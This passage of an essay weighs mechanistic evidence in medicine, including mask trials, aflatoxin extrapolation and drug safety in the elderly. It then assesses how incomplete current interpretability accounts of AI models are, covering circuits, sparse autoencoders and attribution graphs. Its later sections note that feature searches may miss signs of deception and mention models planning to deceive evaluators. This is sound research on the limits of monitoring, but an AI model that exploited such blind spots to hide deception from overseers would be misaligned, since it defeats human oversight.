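Jones and colleagues' main example, a trial run of a pluralist review by Trofimov and Williamson, does little to settle the matter. The review concluded that laws requiring face masks reduce COVID-19 infections, hospitalisations and deaths. The association studies that Jones and colleagues list were all observational, and some did not account for whether people obeyed the law. The reviewers judged the proposed mechanism only "provisionally established". They then took the strength of the association studies as evidence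 that some mechanism must exist, and treated the causal claim as established. This comes close to using the correlation twice. The conclusion may well be true, but the review gives a sceptic little reason to accept it. Trofimov and Williamson also co-wrote the defence with Jones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown, across a range of cases, that pluralist reviews are more reliable than ordinary ones.

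### Mechanisms as a guide to which trials to believe

Ratnayake (2026), in *Mechanisms Matter*, makes the more modest claim that we can use mechanisms to judge whether a trial could have detected the effect it tested for. One of her two examples is a Cochrane review that compared surgical masks with N95 respirators, which filter better and fit more tightly. If infections spread mainly in large droplets that soon fall to the ground, health workers need protection only near sick patients. If they spread in fine particles that hang in the air, workers need it for the whole shift, and a trial in which they wear respirators only at the bedside may miss the benefit.

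Two of the five trials in that comparison were designed around droplet spread. Workers in them wore masks or respirators only for close contact and risky procedures, and the trials found no difference between the two. A third trial randomly assigned 1,669 workers in 19 Beijing hospitals to one of three groups. Respiratory illness occurred in 17.1% of those assigned to wear surgical masks throughout their shifts, 7.2% of those assigned to wear respirators throughout, and 11.8% of those assigned to wear respirators only for risky procedures. The Cochrane reviewers combined the two respirator groups, which hid the difference between continuous and occasional use. They also gave their best overall rating for risk of bias to one of the two trials designed around droplet spread, because the rating does not cover whether a trial's design suits the way the disease spreads.

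That criticism is sound, but the evidence for respirators is weaker than the illness figures suggest. Rates of laboratory-confirmed viral infection in the Beijing trial did not differ significantly (3.3%, 2.2% and 3.3%). Ratnayake says the trial may have been "unlucky". Perhaps it was, but a reviewer who accepts positive results as confirming the mechanism and puts negative ones down to luck will never find the mechanism wrong. In an earlier Beijing trial, workers with fit-tested respirators had more respiratory illness (4.6%) than those whose respirators were not fit-tested (3.3%), although a tighter seal should protect better if the mechanism is right. Chance could explain this too.

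Her other example, long-term psychoanalytic therapy for treatment-resistant depression, is more convincing. The investigators expected patients to change slowly, so they followed 129 of them for two years after an 18-month course. When treatment ended, average depression scores were 16.4 with the therapy and 17.9 without it, which was not a significant difference. Two years later the scores were 15.9 and 20.1, and the difference was significant. If the trial had stopped at 18 months, the therapy would have looked ineffective. The result doesn't show that psychoanalytic theory is correct, since any theory that predicted slow improvement would have led to the same design. But the investigators used the proposed mechanism to make a prediction before the data came in, and the trial could have refuted it.

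### What is left when there is no trial?

For the people and outcomes in a good trial, combining the evidence removes the need for near-complete knowledge of the mechanism, because the trial's result already includes the effects of pathways that nobody has found. Tonelli and Williamson give the example of ivacaftor, a drug for a small group of cystic fibrosis patients whose faulty protein reaches the cell surface but works poorly. Its developers understood a tiny part of how the disease damages the lungs, and trials showed that acting on that part helped. Drotrecogin alfa, a drug for sepsis, came with a long account of possible mechanisms and a favourable first trial, but later trials found no benefit and the drug left the market. The mechanism for ivacaftor was better supported, whereas the sepsis account was speculative and concerned parts of the disease that few doctors thought decisive.

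Without a trial, the argument no longer accounts for unknown pathways. Observational studies can sometimes account for them instead, especially when the effect is too large for any plausible difference between the groups to explain. When the effect is modest, the doctor is no better placed than someone prescribing hormones in 1990. If there are no comparative studies at all, pluralists have nothing to combine with the mechanistic reasoning, so it has to meet Howick's conditions.

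Pluralists can accept this, because they hold that such a claim isn't established but that a doctor may still act on it as a precaution. But deciding whether to take a precaution requires estimating the harm it might do, and an unknown pathway can make that estimate badly wrong. Even when there is a trial, a doctor treating someone older or sicker than its participants has to judge whether the same pathways will operate in the same proportions.

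## Does knowing the mechanism justify predictions about untested cases?

Doctors regularly treat people unlike those in the trials. Howick and colleagues report that investigators sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients, and that even the most effective antidepressants for adults have doubtful effects in children. Applying a result to an untested population is called extrapolation. Many people who distrust mechanisms as proof that a treatment works still rely on them to extrapolate, as the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group did in 1992.

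Guyatt and Glasziou have illustrated the idea in conversation with a hypothetical trial that excluded everyone over 60. The treatment will probably work for someone of 61, because the relevant processes in the body change slowly with age, but it may not work for someone of 90. Glasziou also co-wrote the 2013 paper with Howick and Aronson, which concludes that mechanisms rarely solve the problem.

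A doctor can distrust mechanisms as proof and still use them for extrapolation without being inconsistent. A trial has already measured the net effect of all the pathways, known and unknown, so the doctor only has to judge whether a new patient differs from the trial's participants in some way that matters. But the doctor can't compare pathways that nobody has identified. If an unknown pathway is much stronger at age 90 than at age 50, the doctor can't learn that from the trial's average.

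### What can differ between two populations

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, writes mainly about economic policy, but his account of how populations differ applies to medicine too. They may have different amounts of some factor that changes the treatment's effect, the factor may act more or less strongly, or the causal path may be missing altogether. In a simple version of his equations, the effect of one more unit of treatment is

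$$b + gW$$

where $b$ is the basic effect, $W$ the amount of the other factor, and $g$ how much each unit of that factor adds.

In one of Khosrowi's examples, the effect of schooling on test results may depend on how much supplementary teaching pupils get. Let the effect be $b + gW$, where $W$ is the amount of supplementary teaching, and take invented values of 4 points for $b$ and 1 for $g$. Schooling then adds 7 points where $W$ is 3, so a researcher would predict 5 points for a place where $W$ is 1. But Khosrowi imagines a place where other pupils look down on anyone who needs extra teaching, which damages their confidence. If $g$ is −1 there, the real effect is 3 points, and measuring how much extra teaching the pupils get would not reveal the mistake.

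### The extrapolator's circle

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel rejects the simplest policy for extrapolation, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of the fewest differences between the tested and untested cases.

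Steel argues that a natural improvement, extrapolating only when the two populations share the relevant mechanism, leads to what he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose experiments show that $X$ causes $Y$ in rats by way of $Z$, and researchers want to know whether $X$ causes $Y$ in humans. To establish that humans share the mechanism, they would have to show that, in humans, $X$ causes $Z$ and $Z$ causes $Y$. But that would already answer their question and make the rat experiments redundant. If they haven't shown this, they have no good reason to expect the rat results to hold in humans.

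The safety argument for AI models has the same difficulty. An evaluator wants to know whether a mechanism found in tests will also operate on untested inputs, but any input the evaluator checks is no longer untested. Trott thinks many of the difficulties in language model research are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

### Comparing only some of the steps

Steel's proposed solution, comparative process tracing, has two stages. Researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the population they can study, which he calls the model. They then compare the model with the target population only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. *Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes the method, sets two requirements for any account of extrapolation: it must allow for relevant differences between model and target, and it must work with limited information about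 the target.

Khosrowi represents the mechanism as a chain:

$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

Suppose the species are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$, and every effect of $C$ on $Y$ must pass through $E$, which Steel calls a bottleneck. Researchers then need to compare only $E$. If changing $C$ changes $E$ in the target as it does in the model, any differences earlier in the chain don't block the effect. Researchers still rely on the model for the last step, from $E$ to $Y$.

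Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by moulds that grow on food. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. A randomised trial would have been unethical, so researchers needed another way to tell whether humans were more like rats or mice.

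Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. In the first phase of metabolism, all three convert it in much the same way, though mice do so faster. In the second phase, mice are extremely good at making the product harmless, while rats and humans are not. In rat liver cells, the product attaches to guanine, one of the four bases in DNA. These cells then have unusually many mutations in which a guanine–cytosine pair becomes an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory and in activated cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats, but not in those of unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat was the better guide to humans.

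Relying on animal results alone would have been much less informative. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) reports that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. A National Academies report cites a suggestion that results in rodents and humans may agree no more often than results in rats and mice do. The rat and mouse results for aflatoxin disagreed, so a researcher who didn't know the mechanism would have had little reason to choose one over the other.

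### Did the human evidence make the rats redundant?

Howick and colleagues object that Steel has not escaped the circle. Researchers knew that both phases were similar across species because they had studied them in humans. Howick and colleagues argue that the rat studies added nothing to these human studies. They also complain that the human evidence came from laboratory work on blood samples and did not include clinical outcomes.

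These two complaints work against each other. If the human evidence showed only what happens in cells, it could not by itself establish that aflatoxin gives people cancer. The rat experiments supplied evidence for the remaining step, from damaged DNA to disease. Suppose the human cell studies make it 90% likely that aflatoxin causes these mutations in people, and the rat experiments raise the probability that such mutations lead to cancer from 30% to 80%. The probability that aflatoxin causes cancer by this route then rises from 27% to 72%. Steel's method requires only partial knowledge of the target (here, people), which would not be enough to establish the effect without the model (here, rats).

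The objection is stronger when applied to how researchers find the bottleneck. Howick and colleagues ask how researchers could know that a treatment doesn't bypass it. Extra heartbeats would have looked like a bottleneck before the antiarrhythmic trial, but the drugs killed patients by another route. Comparative process tracing therefore needs something close to Howick's completeness condition for the part of the mechanism it relies on.

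Knowing the mechanism also gives little information about the size of an effect. Trott notes that human cells had more DNA adducts than rat cells did, which might make the rat result a minimum estimate of the danger to people. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, so Trott adds that a sceptic would also want to see rat cells in a dish. The St John's wort study suggested that a laboratory result may not hold in a living body.

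Few people would dispute that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans. AOP-Wiki, a database of the biological steps by which substances cause harm, lists humans among the species in which it does so by damaging DNA, and IARC's *Aflatoxins* (2012) is part of the agency's review of human carcinogens. But this doesn't show that the conclusion came from Steel's method. Population studies had already linked aflatoxin to liver cancer in people, and according to Khosrowi the link remained after researchers allowed for hepatitis B. He mentions that the philosopher Julian Reiss also doubts that the case escapes the circle.

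### Explaining a past effect and predicting a new one

Khosrowi calls the aflatoxin case "attributive" extrapolation, because people had already been exposed and had already developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether the exposure had caused the cancers. In "predictive" extrapolation, nobody in the target population has had the treatment. Doctors deciding whether to give a drug to a new group of patients usually need a prediction, so the aflatoxin case supports their reasoning less than it seems to.

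Khosrowi gives the example of insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria only if people hang them properly. In some places people might use them for fishing instead. If nobody in a region has ever received a net, a survey of existing behaviour cannot show what proportion of people would hang one. Handing out nets and counting infections would show whether they reduce malaria there, but would also make the original study unnecessary.

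Researchers can still learn something by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a free net, as Khosrowi suggests. Neither would show how many infections the nets would prevent, so the original study would still be needed. But people may misjudge their own behaviour or say what they think will get them a net. The mosquito test is more reliable, but it concerns the part of the mechanism least likely to vary with local customs.

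### A nutrition programme that did not travel

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Programme advised mothers in southern India on feeding, provided health care, gave children extra food and weighed them every month. Howick and colleagues report that severe malnutrition fell by at least 33% among children aged 6 to 24 months and by 50% among those aged 6 to 60 months. In a second phase, it fell by an estimated 44% over five years. Bangladesh then tried a similar programme, but independent agencies found little reason to believe that it had any effect.

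Children in the two places presumably benefit from food in much the same way, but the social mechanism that was supposed to get it to them differed. In Bangladesh, the extra food often replaced what other family members would have eaten, instead of adding to what mothers and children ate. Men did the shopping, and in households that included a mother-in-law, she often decided what the children ate. The programme taught mothers, many of whom didn't control the food. Cartwright's point about educating mothers is based on this case.

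Cartwright thinks that knowing the mechanism helps predict whether a programme will work elsewhere. Howick and colleagues reply that planners who knew about the shopping might have done harm. They imagine consultants who arrange for the food to go directly to mothers, after which resentful husbands and mothers-in-law become abusive. This invented case is a reasonable warning about redesigning a programme, but weak evidence against using the mechanism to decide whether to copy the original one. A planner who asked beforehand who bought the food and who fed the children would have had good reason to doubt the programme would work. But planners may not have thought to ask, since people identified these factors only after the programme had failed.

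A new programme can also change the mechanism that planners studied, so even an accurate account of that mechanism may stop being true once the programme begins. Trott describes Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained, including poor villagers who lived on wages. But farmers had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so landowners began renting machines. Wages for field work fell, and landowners no longer had a reason to keep workers loyal with feasts and bonuses.

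### Aspirin after a stroke

Howick and colleagues accept some uses of mechanisms for extrapolation, such as choosing a treatment after a stroke. In an ischaemic stroke something blocks an artery to the brain, while in a haemorrhagic stroke an artery bursts. Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, so it benefits patients who have had an ischaemic stroke but may harm those who have had a haemorrhagic one. A brain scan shows which type a patient has had.

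A later trial gave little support to this plausible warning. Al-Shahi Salman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of antiplatelet therapy after stroke due to intracerebral haemorrhage (RESTART)*, studied people who had bled into the brain while taking drugs to prevent clots. They randomly assigned participants to start or avoid aspirin or a similar drug, typically about 11 weeks after the bleed. Over a median of two years, 12 of the 268 people assigned to start the drugs had another bleed, compared with 23 of the 268 assigned to avoid them. The hazard ratio was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 1.03), so the drugs may even have reduced the risk.

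With longer follow-up, the apparent protection mostly disappeared. *Effects of Antiplatelet Therapy After Stroke Caused by Intracerebral Hemorrhage* gives a hazard ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.55, so a substantial increase in risk is still possible. *Antiplatelet Resumption After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, a 2025 review, calls this the only published randomised trial of the question. *MSC-derived exosomes for hemorrhagic stroke*, a 2026 review, still describes the choice as highly controversial, and a further trial is under way.

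The warning went untested for so long partly because people believed it. Al-Shahi Salman and colleagues note that investigators in earlier trials of these drugs excluded people with a history of major bleeding. If doctors withhold a drug from a group because of its mechanism, and investigators exclude that group from trials for the same reason, nobody finds out whether the warning was correct.

### Benoxaprofen and blood pressure in old age

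Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65. When doctors prescribed it more widely, it killed a number of elderly patients. Howick and colleagues say doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have weaker livers. If a patient's body removes a drug half as fast as the bodies of people in the trial, the same daily dose eventually produces about twice the level in the blood.

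This is a much better warning than a general worry that old people are different, because it identifies a step that changes with age and implies that elderly patients would end up with too much of the drug. Doctors could have checked this by giving a few elderly volunteers a single low dose and measuring how long it stayed in their blood. The result could have shown that the trial's dose was too high for them, though the trial would still have been needed to find out how many patients would die. Still, the liver breaks down many drugs that elderly people take safely, and a doctor who refused to prescribe any of them would do a lot of harm.

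Howick and colleagues also say that drugs for high blood pressure reduce deaths in middle age but may not do so in old age. They cite a 1999 analysis of earlier trials. According to Wiki Journal Club, treated patients aged 80 and over in that analysis had fewer major cardiovascular events and less heart failure, but a higher risk of death overall. By 2013, however, a large trial had found that treatment reduced deaths in this age group. *Treatment of hypertension in patients 80 years of age or older* (2008) reports 64% less heart failure and fewer serious adverse events with treatment, and *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* gives the reduction in deaths from any cause as 21%.

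The investigators excluded anyone with dementia or living in a nursing home, so the participants were healthier than many people their age, and the warning might still apply to frail patients. *No evidence that frailty modifies the positive impact of antihypertensive treatment* tested this in the same trial by scoring each participant on 60 possible health problems, and did not find that frailer participants benefited less. However, *Treatment intentions of general practitioners regarding hypertension in the oldest old* cites an analysis of several trials that found no reduction in total deaths among people aged 80 and over. The original warning also came more from trial data than from a mechanism, so we would learn little about mechanistic reasoning if it failed.

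### Are mechanisms better for warnings?

Howick and colleagues think that mechanisms help most often by "sounding a bell of caution" when a target population is known to differ from the one studied. This fits Maziarz and Stencel's point that one broken link is enough to stop a drug working by a given mechanism. A treatment that works through five steps needs all five to hold in the new population. If each step independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 59%.

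The strength of this argument depends on what the warning says. One relevant difference is enough to justify saying that a trial's result is less reliable for some group of patients. To say that the treatment will harm them, a doctor has to estimate the net effect of all the pathways, which is as difficult as predicting a benefit. For aspirin after a bleed, the mechanism justified uncertainty but did not establish that the drug would do more harm than good. People easily move from claiming uncertainty to claiming harm because withholding a treatment feels cautious, but doctors who kept patients with heart failure off beta-blockers denied them a beneficial treatment.

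Warnings are also informative only if their absence is informative. Suppose researchers apply each of 100 trial results to a new group, and 20 fail to carry over. Two assessors look for differences in the mechanism beforehand.

| Assessor | Warnings among the 20 failures | Warnings among the 80 successes | Failure rate after a warning | Failure rate without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 16 | 40 | 29% | 9% |
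| Warns only on strong grounds | 10 | 4 | 71% | 12% |

Without any assessment, the failure rate is 20%. For either assessor, failure is more likely than that after a warning and less likely when there is none. Someone who accepts mechanisms as grounds for caution therefore has to accept that a careful search that finds no difference gives some support for extrapolating. When the assessor warns readily, the absence of a warning is the more useful result, because it lowers the expected failure rate by more than half, while a warning raises it by less than half.

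Howick and colleagues discuss too few cases to show which assessor doctors resemble. Differences between old and young patients are easy to find, which suggests that many doctors may warn too readily. The benoxaprofen warning was valuable because it concerned a specific step that someone could have checked.

When there is nothing to check beforehand, Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment slowly in the new population and adjusting it according to what happens. This approach is sensible if the harm would be rare or unusual without the treatment, since doctors would notice it quickly. It would have worked badly for the antiarrhythmic drugs, whose harm looked just like the disease.

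## How complete are current accounts of what happens inside AI models?

Researchers could compare aflatoxin's effects in rats and people because they had traced many of the steps from the poison to cancer. Interpretability researchers can record all of a model's activity, but their account of that activity may leave part of it unexplained, hold only for the inputs they tested, or be one of several that fit the tests equally well.

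### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made an early and unusually thorough attempt to explain a whole behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

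Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one head sends along a particular route with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated people, then measured how much the answer changed. They identified 26 heads in seven classes this way. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, some turn attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The others have supporting roles, act only when certain heads are missing, or make the right answer less likely.

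These 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which hold about twice as many parameters as the attention heads. The researchers left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how heads pass information about names to each other, but not what the MLPs contribute. Wang and colleagues list this as a gap in their understanding.

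They also proposed three tests for a circuit. All of them use the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Faithfulness is whether the circuit can do the task without the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences about unrelated people. The score difference fell to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

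Circuit completeness is whether the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task. This is narrower than Howick's completeness condition, because it concerns one task and one kind of sentence. The test is necessary because a model might contain two identical circuits, either of which is enough by itself. An account of only one of them would pass the faithfulness test and still miss half the mechanism. To detect such omissions, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compare what remains:

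$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average score difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $K$ the set of removed heads. The result should be small for every possible $K$, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. The result was small when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, but it reached 3.09 when they searched for the worst case, nearly as large as the model's normal preference of 3.56 for the right name. The sets that gave such large results mostly mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

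Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For each head, the researchers found a condition in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, so every head contributed something.

They then ran the same tests on a smaller circuit that left out some heads with known roles. This circuit was at least as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete, but the worst-case search found similarly large failures in both circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an account includes everything important.

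### What an average score can hide

It is easy to read the 87% as meaning that the circuit does 87% of the work on each sentence. But suppose there are 100 sentences on which the full model does equally well. If the circuit reproduces the model's score fully on 90 of them and gets minus 30% on the other 10, the average is

$$\frac{90 \times 100\% + 10 \times (-30\%)}{100} = 87\%$$

A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name. A circuit could therefore get the same average by being slightly weak on every sentence or by being wrong on a tenth of them. Scores that are too high can also offset scores that are too low. If half the sentences scored 124% and half scored 50%, the average would again be 87%.

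This matters little to someone who wants to know how the model usually does the task, but a safety argument often depends on the rare cases. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting "behavioural coverage", the share of inputs on which the identified components have at least a minimum effect. This would reveal inputs on which those components hardly matter, but it would not show that the account is complete for the remaining inputs, because other components may also have large effects on them.

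The result also depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports that it succeeded on 79.7% of prompts and treats about 80% as normal. Stricter scoring could explain the difference, for example if the audit counted a success only when the right name was the most probable next word. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so other words must often compete with it. If this is the reason, the circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John but not why it sometimes chooses neither.

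Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They cite no source for this range, so it is best read as the impression of experienced researchers. Share of variance is also a different measure from the 87% figure for indirect objects.

### Sparse autoencoders and the part they leave over

Attention heads and MLPs are large units, and each may do many jobs. Researchers who want a finer description often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

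$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present (usually zero), and $e$ is the remainder. The goal of training is to make $e$ small while keeping few features active. These aims conflict because a better reconstruction generally needs more active features, which are harder to understand.

The residue $e$ may contain information that the model uses. Anything the model represents in a way that a few dictionary entries can't capture ends up there, unlabeled. An auditor who searches the features for signs of deception and finds none may have missed signs in the residue, which the search didn't cover.

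One way to judge how much the residue matters is to run the model on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovery", where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

In an invented example, the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 12.0 with the activations set to zero, and 2.5 with the reconstruction. Loss recovery is then 95%, even though the 0.5 increase in loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token has fallen by about 39%. The recovery percentage is high mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. Readers therefore need the actual losses as well as the percentage.

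The features can be misleading too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A monitor that relied on the general feature would then miss some of the cases it should detect. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate, so the size of its dictionary can greatly overstate how much it describes.

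Newer autoencoder designs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active features. According to Barez and colleagues, better scores on these measures don't reliably make the features more useful for other purposes. They add that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured the model's computation, because the autoencoder may produce the same numbers by a different method.

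### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how one state leads to the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs to trace those steps. Barez and colleagues explain that the researchers train "cross-layer transcoders", which read the model's state at each layer and use features to predict what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add to it. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoders to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

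On that prompt, the replacement model's activations match the original's exactly because the researchers copy the original's attention patterns and rescaling factors and add an error term at each layer. The error term is the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one, so if the real output is 100 and the features supply 60, the error term supplies the other 40. The match would be exact even if the features were poor, so it isn't evidence that the graph explains the computation. To judge that, a reader has to look at how much of the output comes from the error terms.

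The researchers tested a fairly small model with 18 layers. When they used only the transcoders' reconstructions, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. Small errors in each layer can accumulate to produce a figure like this. If replacing each layer left the prediction unchanged 96% of the time, independently of the others, replacing all 18 would leave it unchanged about 48% of the time. The test is also strict, because it counts a mismatch even when the model assigned two tokens almost equal probability. Barez and colleagues note that less strict measures might give different results.

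Because the graph copies the attention patterns, it also leaves out why the heads attended where they did. It shows what information they passed on, given where they attended. In the circuit for indirect objects, the decisive step makes certain heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and a graph with fixed attention patterns would not explain that step.

Barez and colleagues also report that transcoders reproduce factual recall and grammar better than complex reasoning or arithmetic. This is unfortunate for safety, because many worrying behaviours, such as planning to deceive an evaluator, presumably require reasoning.

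Cost is a further obstacle for large models. Training the transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. The number of transcoder parameters is proportional to

$$d^2(L^2 + 3L)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the width of the model's internal state. A model twice as deep and four times as wide would need roughly 60 times as many. With the same amount of training data, that suggests something like 230,000 chip-hours. Barez and colleagues call scaling to frontier models intractable, which seems too strong if the only obstacle is cost, because the largest developers could pay for this. A more serious difficulty is that there are few systematic studies of whether the transcoders remain accurate as models grow, although early results suggest that larger transcoders do better.

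Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which makes tracing harder. Each layer contains many small MLPs (the "experts"), from 8 to 256 or more, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If a researcher changes the activity in one layer, the router in a later layer may send the token to different experts. The change in the output then combines the direct effect of the intervention with the effect of the new routing.

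A single measure of how much of a large model researchers can explain would be useful. To illustrate the danger of partial coverage, Barez and colleagues imagine a team that analyses 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. They ask the reader to assume that such a share can be measured. This is a large assumption, because the circuit for indirect objects makes up 18% or 1.1% of the attention heads depending on how one counts. Neither percentage measures the likelihood that the rest of the model contains something dangerous.

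### Accounts that fail on new inputs

Even an account that explains almost everything in the tests may fail on other inputs, just as a trial result for people under 60 may not hold at 90. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on a new kind of input by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model rules out a name by detecting that it has appeared twice, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The model then scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

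This is a success for mechanistic reasoning, because the researchers used the circuit to find a weakness outside the sentences they had analysed. But they could not tell from the circuit how often the model would fail. Some heads also behaved in ways that the analysis did not cover, attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The researchers concede that someone could have found the sentences that exposed the weakness without knowing the circuit.

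In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested the problem more systematically. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting, to predict which type should close next. They then simplified the numbers that determine where an attention head attends, keeping only the few dimensions along which those numbers varied most. Interpretability researchers often do this to make a model easier to understand.

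On familiar arrangements of brackets, a version with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level, but lost finer distinctions the model needed for new arrangements.

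Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification with the opposite flaw, forcing the head to attend only to the bracket it matched best. This worked well on every test except sequences with deeper nesting, where the original model was right about 75% of the time and the simplified one did slightly better. For safety, this is the more dangerous flaw, because someone who studied the simplified model would expect correct behaviour in cases where the real model fails.

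The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed the predictions more often in languages the models had not seen. The effect was largest for a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so an account that fails on one kind of new input may still work on another.

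Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that they fitted some of the simplifications to familiar data, so including more varied data might help. The other is that a model may only weakly represent a feature it depends on in unusual cases. If a feature accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, for example, a method that keeps the largest sources of variation will discard it, and tests on familiar inputs will show almost no loss. But the simplified model will be wrong on the rare inputs where that feature decides the answer.

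These were tiny models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also work differently from the methods they tested, so the gap may not be the same size for these newer tools. Its cause plausibly applies to them too, since researchers also fit them to a sample of activations. Barez and colleagues report that tests of transcoders have mostly used short sequences like those in their training data, and have not adequately covered unusual or adversarial inputs. They also warn that autoencoder features may respond unreliably when inputs differ from the training data.

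### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of the same network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such competing explanations in networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

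They searched in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, then worked out what each neuron in them might be computing. Many different parts reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a given part had several valid interpretations. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons whose activity matched its steps. They tested each match by copying activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly in several places in the network.

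For example, there are different ways to compute exclusive or, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two methods give the same answer for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "both" are true in the first method, while "A without B" and "B without A" are false in the second. Someone who knew only the network's answers could not tell which steps it had used.

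A network with four possible inputs gives researchers very little evidence for ruling out explanations of how it works. A large language model can take an enormous number of inputs, which might eliminate most rival explanations, but it also has far more parts and possible algorithms, so there are more rivals to eliminate. Méloux and colleagues show that a perfect score on the usual tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique. Their experiments can't show how common this problem is in large models, where checking every candidate explanation is impossible.

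Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence from larger models. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, the two runs often share fewer than half of their features. Broad groups of features are more consistent, and features that are common and clear tend to reappear. Rare features vary most, which is a problem for anyone looking for a dangerous behaviour that occurs only in unusual situations.

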